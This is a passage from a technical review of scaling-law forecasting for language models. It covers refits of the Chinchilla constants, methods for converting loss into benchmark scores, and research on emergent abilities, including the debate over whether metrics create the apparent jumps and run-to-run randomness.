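All three causes distorted the results of small models more than those of large ones, which gave the fitted line the wrong slope. The error grows when a forecaster extends the line to a large model, even though nothing went wrong in that model's training.

### Two forecasts from the same experiments

Different constants can fit the same experiments and still give different forecasts. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read the sizes, compute and losses of 240 of Hoffmann's models off a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fit, as printed, and the new one are

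L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 and

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The table covers a model of Chinchilla's size and one with ten times the parameters and ten times the training text, which takes 100 times the compute.

| | Hoffmann | Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Size term, 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
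| **Predicted loss** | **1.94** | **1.97** |
| Size term, 700 billion parameters | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Data term, 14 trillion tokens | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| **Predicted loss** | **1.81** | **1.89** |

The gap between the forecasts grows from 0.037 to 0.072. For the smaller model, Hoffmann's lower irreducible loss and larger data term nearly cancel out. With more text, both data terms shrink towards zero, but the difference in irreducible loss remains.

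A gap of 0.07 corresponds to a large difference in compute. A developer would need less than five times Chinchilla's compute to reach a loss of 1.89 according to Hoffmann's constants, but 100 times according to Besiroglu's. Hoffmann's forecast of 1.81 for the larger model is slightly below Besiroglu's irreducible loss, so according to the newer fit, no amount of compute would be enough to reach it.

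Rounding causes part of the disagreement. Hoffmann's team rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by roughly 13% at 100 billion tokens. With the unrounded constants, the forecasts are 1.92 and 1.81, and the gap to Besiroglu's grows only by half, from 0.053 to 0.080. Most of the rest arose because the fitting program stopped before finding the best constants, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. Stopping early also explains the team's implausibly narrow range for a, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

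The newer constants are the better choice. They fit the chart's data more closely and imply about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, in line with Hoffmann's other two methods, whereas the original constants imply about 70. But the newer estimate of irreducible loss has a standard error of 0.03, nearly as large as the gap between the two forecasts for the smaller model. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also becomes less certain with scale, and for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the newer fit is consistent with 4 to 40. The practical advice has proved more reliable than the constants, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it after varying the original analysis in several ways.

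### Forecasts of much larger models

The best-known successful prediction is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It fitted their losses with the formula that depends on compute alone, including a term for irreducible loss. The company predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training started, without using any results from that run. OpenAI describes the prediction as highly accurate, and the report's chart shows GPT-4 on the fitted curve.

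OpenAI measured the loss on its own program code, which was not in the training data. A company that controls every detail of its training can evidently forecast loss across a factor of 10,000 in compute. But the report gives neither the fitted constants nor the size of the error, and it covers only one model. OpenAI worked hard on methods that behave the same way at every scale, so developers without such methods should expect larger errors.

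A more recent test is easier to check because the project published its training runs. Delphi is a series of 88 runs by the Marin Community, an open research project, all trained with the same recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of predicting the loss of the seven largest runs from the other 81. The largest run used 333 times as much compute as the largest of the 81. The Delphi team's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average, while a standard fit of Hoffmann's formula was off by 0.149. The best method, which used a statistical model to correct the formula's errors, was off by 0.009. Its error grew with compute, from about 0.005 at 10²¹ FLOP to 0.032 at 10²³.

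A shared recipe does not guarantee a good forecast. The standard fit to the same small runs had eight times the error of the Delphi team's forecast.

### How small the experiments can be

If developers could learn the formula from tiny models, forecasts would take very little computing power. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the main obstacle was poor tuning, although many researchers had concluded that models with fewer than about 100 million parameters are too erratic for this. Before each training run, a developer chooses settings such as the learning rate and the batch size, which is how much text the model processes between adjustments. A poor choice can make a small model perform much worse than it could.

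They fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked it on models with 67 to 134 million, and tested it on models with 268 million. They then varied the number of configurations (combinations of settings) they tried at each size. With 4 configurations, the losses showed no scaling law. With 16, the pattern was still too noisy for a reliable estimate. With 64, the pattern was clear, but forecasts for larger models were still poor. Those forecasts were accurate only with 256.

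Larger models were easier to tune. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen configurations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tries equally few configurations at every size, the small models will fall further short of their best loss than the larger ones, so the fitted curve will be too steep and the forecast for the large model too optimistic. The extra tuning that small models need takes relatively little compute, because one run with a billion parameters uses as much as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

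Even with good tuning, forecasts far beyond the data are still risky. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula separately to several samples of 128 runs each. The curves were close together near the data but diverged further out, mainly because the estimates of the irreducible loss varied. The tested range was also modest, since the largest model tested was only eight times the size of the largest one used for fitting.

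Uncertainty about the irreducible loss can change which of two designs looks better. The same study compared two transformer designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they place the layers that keep the model's internal numbers in a stable range. Pre-norm did better at every size tested. When the researchers estimated a separate irreducible loss for each design, post-norm appeared to do better at sizes far beyond the experiments, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they assumed the same irreducible loss for both. They preferred pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they tested.

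### How forecasts fail, and how to notice

Small models are too poorly tuned to use for fitting if the best loss at a given size keeps dropping as the developer tries more configurations. Irregular losses from one size to the next are another sign of poor tuning. The developer has to keep tuning until further attempts make little difference, which takes longest for the smallest models.

Changing the training text can change all five constants, including the irreducible loss. A developer can check for this before paying for a large run by training small models on the new mix and seeing whether they still fall on the old curve. Some researchers instead include the data's properties in the formula. *InfoLaw* (2026) accounts for the text's quality, mix and repetition. Its error averaged 0.15% and was at most 0.96% for mixes and model sizes it had not been fitted to, with up to 7 billion parameters.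 Hoffmann's models were rarely trained on the same text twice, so when a developer repeats text many times, D should count the repeated text only as the amount of new text it is worth.

**A change of method.** A new model design or training procedure can make the curve steeper, as the transformer did, so the developer has to fit it again at several sizes. The curve can also be wrong for a model whose ratio of text to parameters is very different from that of the models used to fit it. Hoffmann's formula adds the size and data terms, but the value of more text may depend on the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026) tested a formula that links the two. On one large set of runs, it reduced the error in extrapolating to larger models from 1.48% to 0.47%. Errors that grow steadily with the number of tokens per parameter suggest that a formula has this problem.

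Curves that fit the losses of small models about equally well can give very different forecasts for much larger ones. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including the one reconstructed from Hoffmann's chart. For each set, they looked for other constants that matched the measured losses at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Some of this spread arose because the standard fits were not the best possible. But in a set of artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best one still differed by a factor of 75.

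The irreducible loss is usually the weakest part of a distant forecast. Some forecasters leave it out, which makes the formula easier to fit but lets the predicted loss fall towards zero. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports that this made the forecast 0.50 too low for a model with 12 billion parameters. Kaplan's team also left it out, and noticed that their formulas would contradict each other at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Beyond that point, the loss predicted by the formula for compute was lower than the minimum possible under the formula for data.

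*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends checking the fit's remaining errors for a trend before committing a larger budget. If the formula predicts too high a loss for the smallest models, too low for the middle ones and too high again for the largest, the true curve bends in a way the formula does not capture. Hoffmann's team found such a bend when it fitted the smallest, middle and largest thirds of its results separately and got different slopes.

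A forecaster can also repeat the fit many times, leaving out different runs, and report the range of losses predicted for the planned model. If that range is wider than the improvement the developer hopes to gain, it makes sense to train one more model of intermediate size first. Once the large run has started, its early losses provide another check, because Kaplan and colleagues found that the early part of a training curve roughly predicts the rest.

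## From loss to scores on particular tasks

To forecast a model's score on a task, researchers usually predict its loss from compute, then convert that loss into a score using a curve fitted to smaller models. The conversion is less reliable than the loss prediction because a score also depends on things that loss doesn't measure, such as how much probability the model gives to wrong answers.

### The two-step method

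The loss in the previous section measures how well a model predicts general text. To forecast a score, researchers often use a narrower measure, the task loss. They show the model a question from the benchmark and measure its loss on the tokens of the right answer. Task loss falls with compute along the same kind of curve as general loss:

task loss = E + A × (C/10¹⁸)^(−α),

where C is compute and the forecaster estimates E, A and α from small models. An S-shaped curve then converts the task loss into a score:

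score = 1 / (1 + e^(s × task loss − b)),

where s sets how steep the curve is and b sets where it rises. The score runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect result.

In an invented example with E = 0.6, A = 1.2, α = 0.2, s = 6 and b = 5, a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP has a task loss of 1.08 and a score of 19%. With 10²² FLOP, the task loss falls to 0.79 and the score rises to 56%.

The scores of small models may not be enough to determine the shape of the S. Suppose the forecaster has only two small models, with task losses of 1.3 and 1.1. The curve above predicts scores of 6% and 17%. A steeper curve, with s = 8 and b = 7.4, predicts 5% and 20%. On a test of 200 questions, luck alone could produce differences this small, so the forecaster cannot tell which curve is right. But for the model with a task loss of 0.79, the first curve predicts 56% and the steeper one 75%.

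The constants fitted for one series of models and one benchmark also do not carry over to others. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a different way of fitting to overcome this limitation of the usual two-step method. The two-step method can still work well, particularly for averages of many forecasts, because some of the errors cancel. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), for example, the researchers fitted both curves for each of 17 tasks, averaged the predicted scores and rescaled the average to match CORE, a combined score on 22 tasks. They predicted a score of 0.384 for a model of 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP that they had left out of every fit, and the model scored 0.387. This result covers one model and a selected set of tasks, so it shows only that such accuracy is possible.

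Some forecasters fit the score directly to compute, without using the loss. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, using versions of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Their formula also includes the length of the input, because a model does better when the input contains more worked examples. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which took about five times as much compute as the 13-billion one, the forecasts were within about 3 points in arithmetic, common sense and translation. For Gemma-2-2B, a small model from another family, the common-sense forecast was 26 points too low. Compute alone does not capture the differences in data and training between families.

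### How probabilities become a multiple-choice score

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced where the link between compute and score weakens. They studied multiple-choice benchmarks, on which evaluation software works out a score as follows:

1. It computes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. This is the task loss with its sign reversed.
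2. It turns the logarithm back into a probability. The figure is usually small, because the model could have written many other things.
3. It does the same for the wrong answers, and divides the right answer's probability by the total for all the answers on offer. The result is the right answer's share.
4. It awards a point if the right answer has the largest share, and nothing otherwise.

The researchers tested five model families, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the result at each stage followed compute, using a correlation that equals 1 if every increase in compute improves the result. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first stage. Turning logarithms into probabilities did not change the correlation, because it leaves the models in the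 same order. After the division, only about 40% of questions stayed above 0.75, and awarding points lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

The division weakens the link because the result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Larger models usually give more probability to the wrong answers as well as to the right one, probably because they are better at recognising what an answer to the question might look like. The size of this increase varies enormously between questions. Awarding points then weakens the link further, because a narrow lead for the right answer earns the same points as a wide one.

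In the invented example below, three models answer the same question, which has one right answer and three wrong ones. Each answer is a single token.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.080 |
| Probability of each other wrong answer | 0.010 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
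| Right answer's share | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Task loss | 3.91 | 3.91 | 2.81 |
| Point | yes | no | no |

A and B give the right answer the same probability, but only A gets the point, because B concentrates its remaining probability on one wrong answer. C also gets no point, even though its task loss is much lower than A's. No wrong answer can beat a right answer that has more than 50% of the probability, but below 50%, the right answer's probability is a poor guide to whether the point is scored.

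The Brier score gives partial credit by adding up the squared differences between each answer's share and the ideal, which is 100% for the right answer and 0% for the others. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it tracked compute hardly any better than the right answer's share did, because it also depends on the wrong answers.

These correlations are for single questions. A benchmark averages hundreds of questions, so its overall score can be much smoother. The researchers reply that the fluctuations do not simply cancel. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the score changes only if a different answer becomes the most probable. This is a good reason to expect errors in a benchmark forecast, but it does not show how large they will be. The researchers suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong answer to every question, which nobody had yet shown to work.

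### How often scores follow the loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often loss predicts task scores. Using results from one earlier study (Gadre and colleagues, 2024), they compared models' scores on 46 tasks with the models' loss on general text. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against an exponential transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this standard. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

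The 39% comes from one study's models and is not a general success rate for forecasts. Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks without a numerical threshold for a close fit, so another team might count differently. A straight line is also a strict standard, since some of the 28 irregular tasks followed an S-shaped curve, which the two-step method allows for. However, such a curve is hard to extend from its flat lower end.

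Small changes in set-up could reverse a trend. Gadre's team trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, two large text collections. At the same loss, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, when the team measured loss on C4 text, but the C4 models did better when it measured loss on program code. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons.

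The researchers also compared results on ten tasks used by both Gadre's team and Magnusson and colleagues (2025). On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but improved steadily in Magnusson's. The two teams had used different model designs and question formats, and Gadre's version had fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's results showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one.

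A task can appear to scale strangely because its benchmark contains errors, so forecasters should check the answer key before concluding that the ability itself scales that way. One version of the evaluation software contained wrong answers for a task called SocialIQA. Gadre's team had used that version for at least some experiments, so Lourie and colleagues left the task out.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

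Researchers call it inverse scaling when larger models do worse on a task than smaller ones. McKenzie and colleagues (2023) collected examples through a public contest. In one, the model had to end a famous saying with an unusual word, and larger models were more likely to write the familiar ending. They had learned the saying better, which lowers the loss on ordinary text but makes this task harder.

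Many of these declines did not last. Wei and colleagues (2023) tested larger models, trained with up to five times as much compute, on the contest's eleven winning tasks. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, scores fell at first and then recovered, so a forecaster who extended the decline would have predicted the wrong direction. Lourie and colleagues also found inverse scaling among Gadre's tasks, and those declines may not continue in larger models either.

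### Forecasts that use more than the average loss

Two models can have the same average loss but different abilities, so researchers have looked for additional information that would make forecasts more precise. Knowing the training text helps. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared over 6,000 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, mostly from small models. Models with the same training text and general loss had similar task losses, even when their designs were very different.

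For example, the researchers trained a transformer and a Mamba model, which processes text in a different way, on about 8 billion tokens of educational web pages. Each model had roughly 420 million parameters. Both reached a loss of 2.90 on similar unseen pages, and the average task loss was 4.04 for the transformer and 3.88 for the Mamba model. When the researchers trained the transformer on C4 instead, its average task loss was 4.78. On the exam benchmark MMLU, this change raised its task loss from 2.24 to 5.33. A developer can therefore often keep the same curve from general loss to task loss after changing only the model's design, but needs a new one after changing the training text.

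Even so, equal loss does not guarantee equal scores, because task loss leaves out the wrong answers. The Mamba models never beat guessing on ARC-Challenge, although their task loss there followed the expected curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also described a pattern across checkpoints they already had, rather than forecasting a larger model.

**Scores on other benchmarks.** An earlier approach predicts a model's score on one task from its scores on several others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the results of 77 models on eight standard benchmarks. They condensed these results into three measures, which captured about 97% of the variation between models, and fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the score on a new task from those measures.

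For most tests, "Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted the curve to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. On two-digit multiplication, where the paper used a lower compute limit, the typical error was about 10 points, compared with 35 for a forecast from compute. On unscrambling words, it was 6 points, compared with 11. The paper's formulas were published in May 2024, and their forecasts held up well when checked four months later on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

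Ruan and colleagues also used weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, with errors of roughly 1.5 points on one benchmark and 6 on another. But they needed GPT-4's scores on the standard benchmarks. The method can spare researchers from running a difficult test on an existing model, but to apply it to a model that does not exist yet, they would first have to forecast that model's standard scores.

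Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict how a model's scores will change later in training. The network learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. It uses the model's scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, which contain more information than their average.

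The network was given the first 20% of a run and predicted scores on 66 tasks over the rest, so its forecasts extended up to five times as far as its data. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve. The S-shaped curve used the true future loss, so its errors came entirely from converting loss into scores. This is direct evidence that the conversion step is weak even when the loss forecast is perfect.

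The tests included models with up to 12 billion parameters and one that was not a pure transformer. About 90% of the improvement came from using the earlier scores and a more flexible method, and about 10% from the individual token probabilities. The errors were small partly because of the choice of models and tasks. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from the training runs would have given an error of only 3.9 points. The method also needs a run that has already started, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether to start one.

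A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the steps of a good solution well. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, therefore showed models an expert's worked solution and measured how well they predicted each token. One of their 80 measures is how often the solution's next token is among the model's five most likely predictions. They call these measures proxy metrics because they stand in for the score on the task.

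Patel and colleagues tested whether proxy metrics could forecast benchmark scores during the training of one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B. Using checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps, they fitted curves relating the proxy metrics to scores on ten benchmarks, then tested the curves at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into the run. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. However, the proxy metrics did best on only five of the ten benchmarks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, forecasts from the proxy metrics were off by 0.3 points and those from loss by 9.4. On an easier set of science questions, forecasts from loss were off by only 0.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the proxy metrics. The researchers have not shown that the curves also extend from small models to larger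 ones.

All these methods work poorly when every available model scores close to zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes the test easier by giving each small model varying amounts of help, such as the first part of a worked solution. It then fits one formula relating score to both compute and the amount of help. The forecast for a larger model is the formula's value at that model's compute with zero help.

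The method assumes that showing a model part of the solution has a similar effect to training it with more compute. Suppose that revealing another tenth of the solution raises scores as much as using ten times the compute. If a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP scores 25% when shown three tenths of the solution, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP should score about 25% with no help.

The best test used Delphi, the open series of training runs from the previous section. The researchers fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, then predicted how a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute would score on school mathematics problems. The model scored 25.9%, within 3 points of the forecast. A standard curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

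The 3-point result required a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced the small model's choice of each token. It also depended on repeated training runs. With one run instead of three for most model sizes, the average error across all the Delphi forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that Delphi was the only one of their five families built for studying scaling, so it is hard to know how accurate the method will be for other models.

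### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on what the forecaster already has: a series of small models, a run in progress or a finished model.

| Question | Method | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| How will a larger model with the same recipe do on average over many tasks? | Two steps, with a separate fit for each task | The forecast misses the largest existing model after the forecaster leaves it out of the fit |
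| How will it do on one task that small models can already partly do? | Two steps, using task loss | Models with the same task loss have clearly different scores |
| How will it do on a task where small models score near zero? | Hints | Different kinds of hint give very different forecasts |
| How will a run in progress end? | Earlier scores or proxy metrics | New scores keep falling outside the predicted range |
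| How will a finished model do on an expensive new test? | Scores on other benchmarks | Models with similar standard scores do very differently on the new test |

A method can fit the small models well and still forecast poorly. On HellaSwag, the forecast from loss closely fitted the early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B but missed the final score by 9 points. As with loss, the forecaster should test the method on held-back models or on the latest part of a run, predicting about as far ahead as in the real forecast.

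Most of these methods also assume that the models have had the same post-training, which can change scores even when pretraining stays the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead uses results from many models to estimate what score developers can realistically reach after post-training, given a pretraining budget. This is useful to forecasters outside a developer who don't know how it trains its models. If newer models regularly exceed the estimated limit, post-training has improved and the forecaster has to fit the limit again.

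## Abilities that appear suddenly

An emergent ability is one that smaller models seem to lack and larger models show, with no visible gradual improvement in between. Such abilities are hard to forecast from small models, because their scores are all near zero and show no trend to extend. Researchers disagree about how many of these jumps reflect a sudden change in the models and how many result from the scoring method.

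### The jumps that researchers reported

The term "emergent" became common after Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, used it for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones do not. They concluded that nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. Their evidence came from previously published results in which scores stayed at the level of random guessing up to some scale and then rose well above it.

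On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. Some techniques followed the same pattern. Asking a model to write out its reasoning improved answers to mathematics problems only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more.

Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how a flat trend can mislead. GPT-3 scored at chance even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault and suggested one that reads text in both directions. PaLM, which lacked that feature, later rose above chance when Google trained it with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times as much as GPT-3.

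The models were often too far apart in size to show how sudden the jumps were, as with GPT-3's arithmetic in the first section. Wei and colleagues also warned that better training data could lower the scale at which an ability appears.

### How scoring can create a jump

Many of the jumps come from the choice of score, according to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). (Schaeffer later led the study of multiple-choice scoring in the previous section.) Suppose an answer is L tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

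score = p^L = e^(−L × loss),

where the loss is the model's average loss on the tokens of the answer. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Loss per token | Chance of getting each token right | Average number of right tokens | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.22 | 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.11 | 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The model's score rises by 11 points between the first two rows, where it gains three tokens, and by 55 points between the last two, where it gains less than one. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has a 90% chance of failing every question on a 100-question test, which would make it appear to have no ability.

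Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's jump in arithmetic by having models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved gradually with model size. When they kept the strict score but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance, and scores fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts.

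Only four model sizes were available to test, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so the data cannot rule out a sudden jump between those two. The formula is also only approximate, because errors tend to occur together. For example, one forgotten carry can make several digits wrong. If errors always occurred together, a model with an 80% chance of getting each token right would get 80% of its answers right, instead of the 11% the formula gives.

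The second piece of evidence comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the jumps that researchers had reported there appeared under just two scores, exact match and the usual multiple-choice score. This share is weaker evidence if those two scores are also the most common in the collection. A more direct test applied the Brier score to Google's LaMDA models on tasks where their performance had seemed to jump, and the jumps disappeared.

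*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) extends the argument to models that always write their most probable token. The original formula covers only models that pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The paper found that the chance of the right token ranking first also rises smoothly with model size, and that raising this chance to the power of the answer's length reproduces the S-shaped jumps.

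Forecasters should therefore predict performance per token first and then calculate the strict score from it. The strict score is still not easy to predict, because the calculation magnifies small errors. For a 100-token answer, a 0.98 chance of getting each token right gives a score of 13%, while a 0.99 chance gives 37%.

### Jumps that remain under other scores

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answers fell while scores were still at chance. They thought that scoring long answers as entirely right or wrong was only part of the explanation for sudden jumps, because jumps also occur on tasks where the model only picks a category.

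The most thorough reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained over 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and compared the models' scores on twelve benchmarks with their loss. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of school mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which they began to rise. This threshold was the same for every model size that reached it.

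For the exam questions, Du and colleagues then replaced the usual score with the probability of the right answer, and the turning point remained. They also tried the Brier score, where lower is better. It improved before the loss reached 2.2, but they argued that this didn't mean the models were getting better at answering the questions. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that gives a wrong option 70% and the others 10% each scores 1.32. It can improve to 0.75 by spreading its probabilities evenly, without learning anything about the answer. The models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the turning point. Some of the smooth Brier curves for LaMDA might have the same explanation.

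These results show a bend in the curve followed by a gradual rise in scores, rather than a sudden jump. They also weaken the idea that only large models have emergent abilities, because a small model trained for long enough can reach the same loss. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this mix of text, and nobody could have known it until a model had passed it.

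Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA also remained when answers were scored by probability instead of as right or wrong. They added that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice. A program with one wrong character, for example, may not run. This is compatible with the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, who asked whether the underlying progress is sudden. Whether or not it is, people who have to prepare for models that write working programs face a jump in that ability.

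Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that strict scoring can make steady progress look like a sudden jump, and that this probably explains the apparent jump in GPT-3's arithmetic. Their critics have shown that it does not explain every case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reaches the same conclusion, citing sudden changes in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. Researchers do not yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works.

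### Why an ability might appear suddenly

One explanation is that gains on some questions offset losses on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks and sorted the questions by how well the smaller models did on them. As scale increased, performance on the hard questions got worse and then improved, while performance on the easy ones improved, dipped and improved again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until performance was improving on both groups, and then the overall score rose sharply.

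A physics question from MMLU shows how a model can get worse. The model must choose from where heat "doesn't flow", according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is from cold to hot without external energy, but the smaller models gave this the lowest probability of the four options, 0.18 on average. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't". A slightly better model may have learned more physics but still fail to account for the negation, so it gives the wrong answer a higher probability.

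Some of the pattern probably comes from the sorting. If models simply become more confident as they grow, the questions on which they happened to favor a wrong answer will end up in the hard group and show a decline. The dip on easy questions is harder to explain this way. Wu and Lo do not claim that all emergent abilities follow the pattern.

They also used it to forecast, by fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions, averaging them and converting the result into a score. This method predicted the coming rise on MMLU, which an ordinary S-shaped curve missed. But they had two advantages that a real forecaster would lack. They picked the threshold by hand after seeing where scores took off, and they chose the shapes of the curves to match the pattern they expected.

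**Luck in training.** Developers usually train one model of each size, which hides how much the result depends on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, differing only in random seed, which affects things like the starting parameters. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

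In an invented example, successful training runs score 80% and failed ones score 0%. The chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%, so the average score over many runs rises steadily, from 8% to 24%, 48% and then 72%. But a developer who trains one model of each size will most likely see scores of 0%, 0%, 80% and 80%, and report a jump.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a smooth score based on each answer's worst-predicted token, so strict scoring did not create them. Models with fewer than three layers never succeeded, but a group of successful runs appeared as soon as models had three. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so someone with a single run of each size could easily overestimate the minimum size needed.

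Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers took a finished model with 0.5 billion parameters and, 80 separate times, replaced part of it with random values and trained it further. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training text, some of the resulting models scored near 0% on MMLU and others 25% or more. A model with 1.5 billion parameters always did about as well as guessing or better. The low-scoring models had failed to answer in the required format, so the split mostly reflected whether a model had learned how a multiple-choice test works, and it is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

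Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same randomness in ordinary language models trained from scratch. They compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to, and others learned at widely different points in training. Every run succeeded at the two largest sizes, and larger models learned earlier on average.

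They also looked for what changed inside the models. A transformer has many attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on at each step. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the ability appeared and copied them into the model from just before. This recovered most of the ability, which is good evidence that the model had lacked it because it hadn't yet learned these patterns. The tests were simple, often a single prompt, and nobody knows how much luck matters for complex abilities in the largest models. A cautious forecast for one planned training run would therefore give both a probability that the ability appears and a predicted score.

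### Early warning from small models

Snell and colleagues developed a way to predict a jump while every available model still scores at chance level. It relies on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models rise above chance at a higher loss, meaning that weaker models already show the ability. The more examples they used, the earlier the jump came. The method has four steps:

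1. Save copies of a small model at many points in its training.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different numbers of examples, and record the loss at which scores start to rise for each number.
3. Fit a curve to these turning points: E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C, where D is the number of examples, E(D) is the loss at the turning point, and k, α and C are constants.
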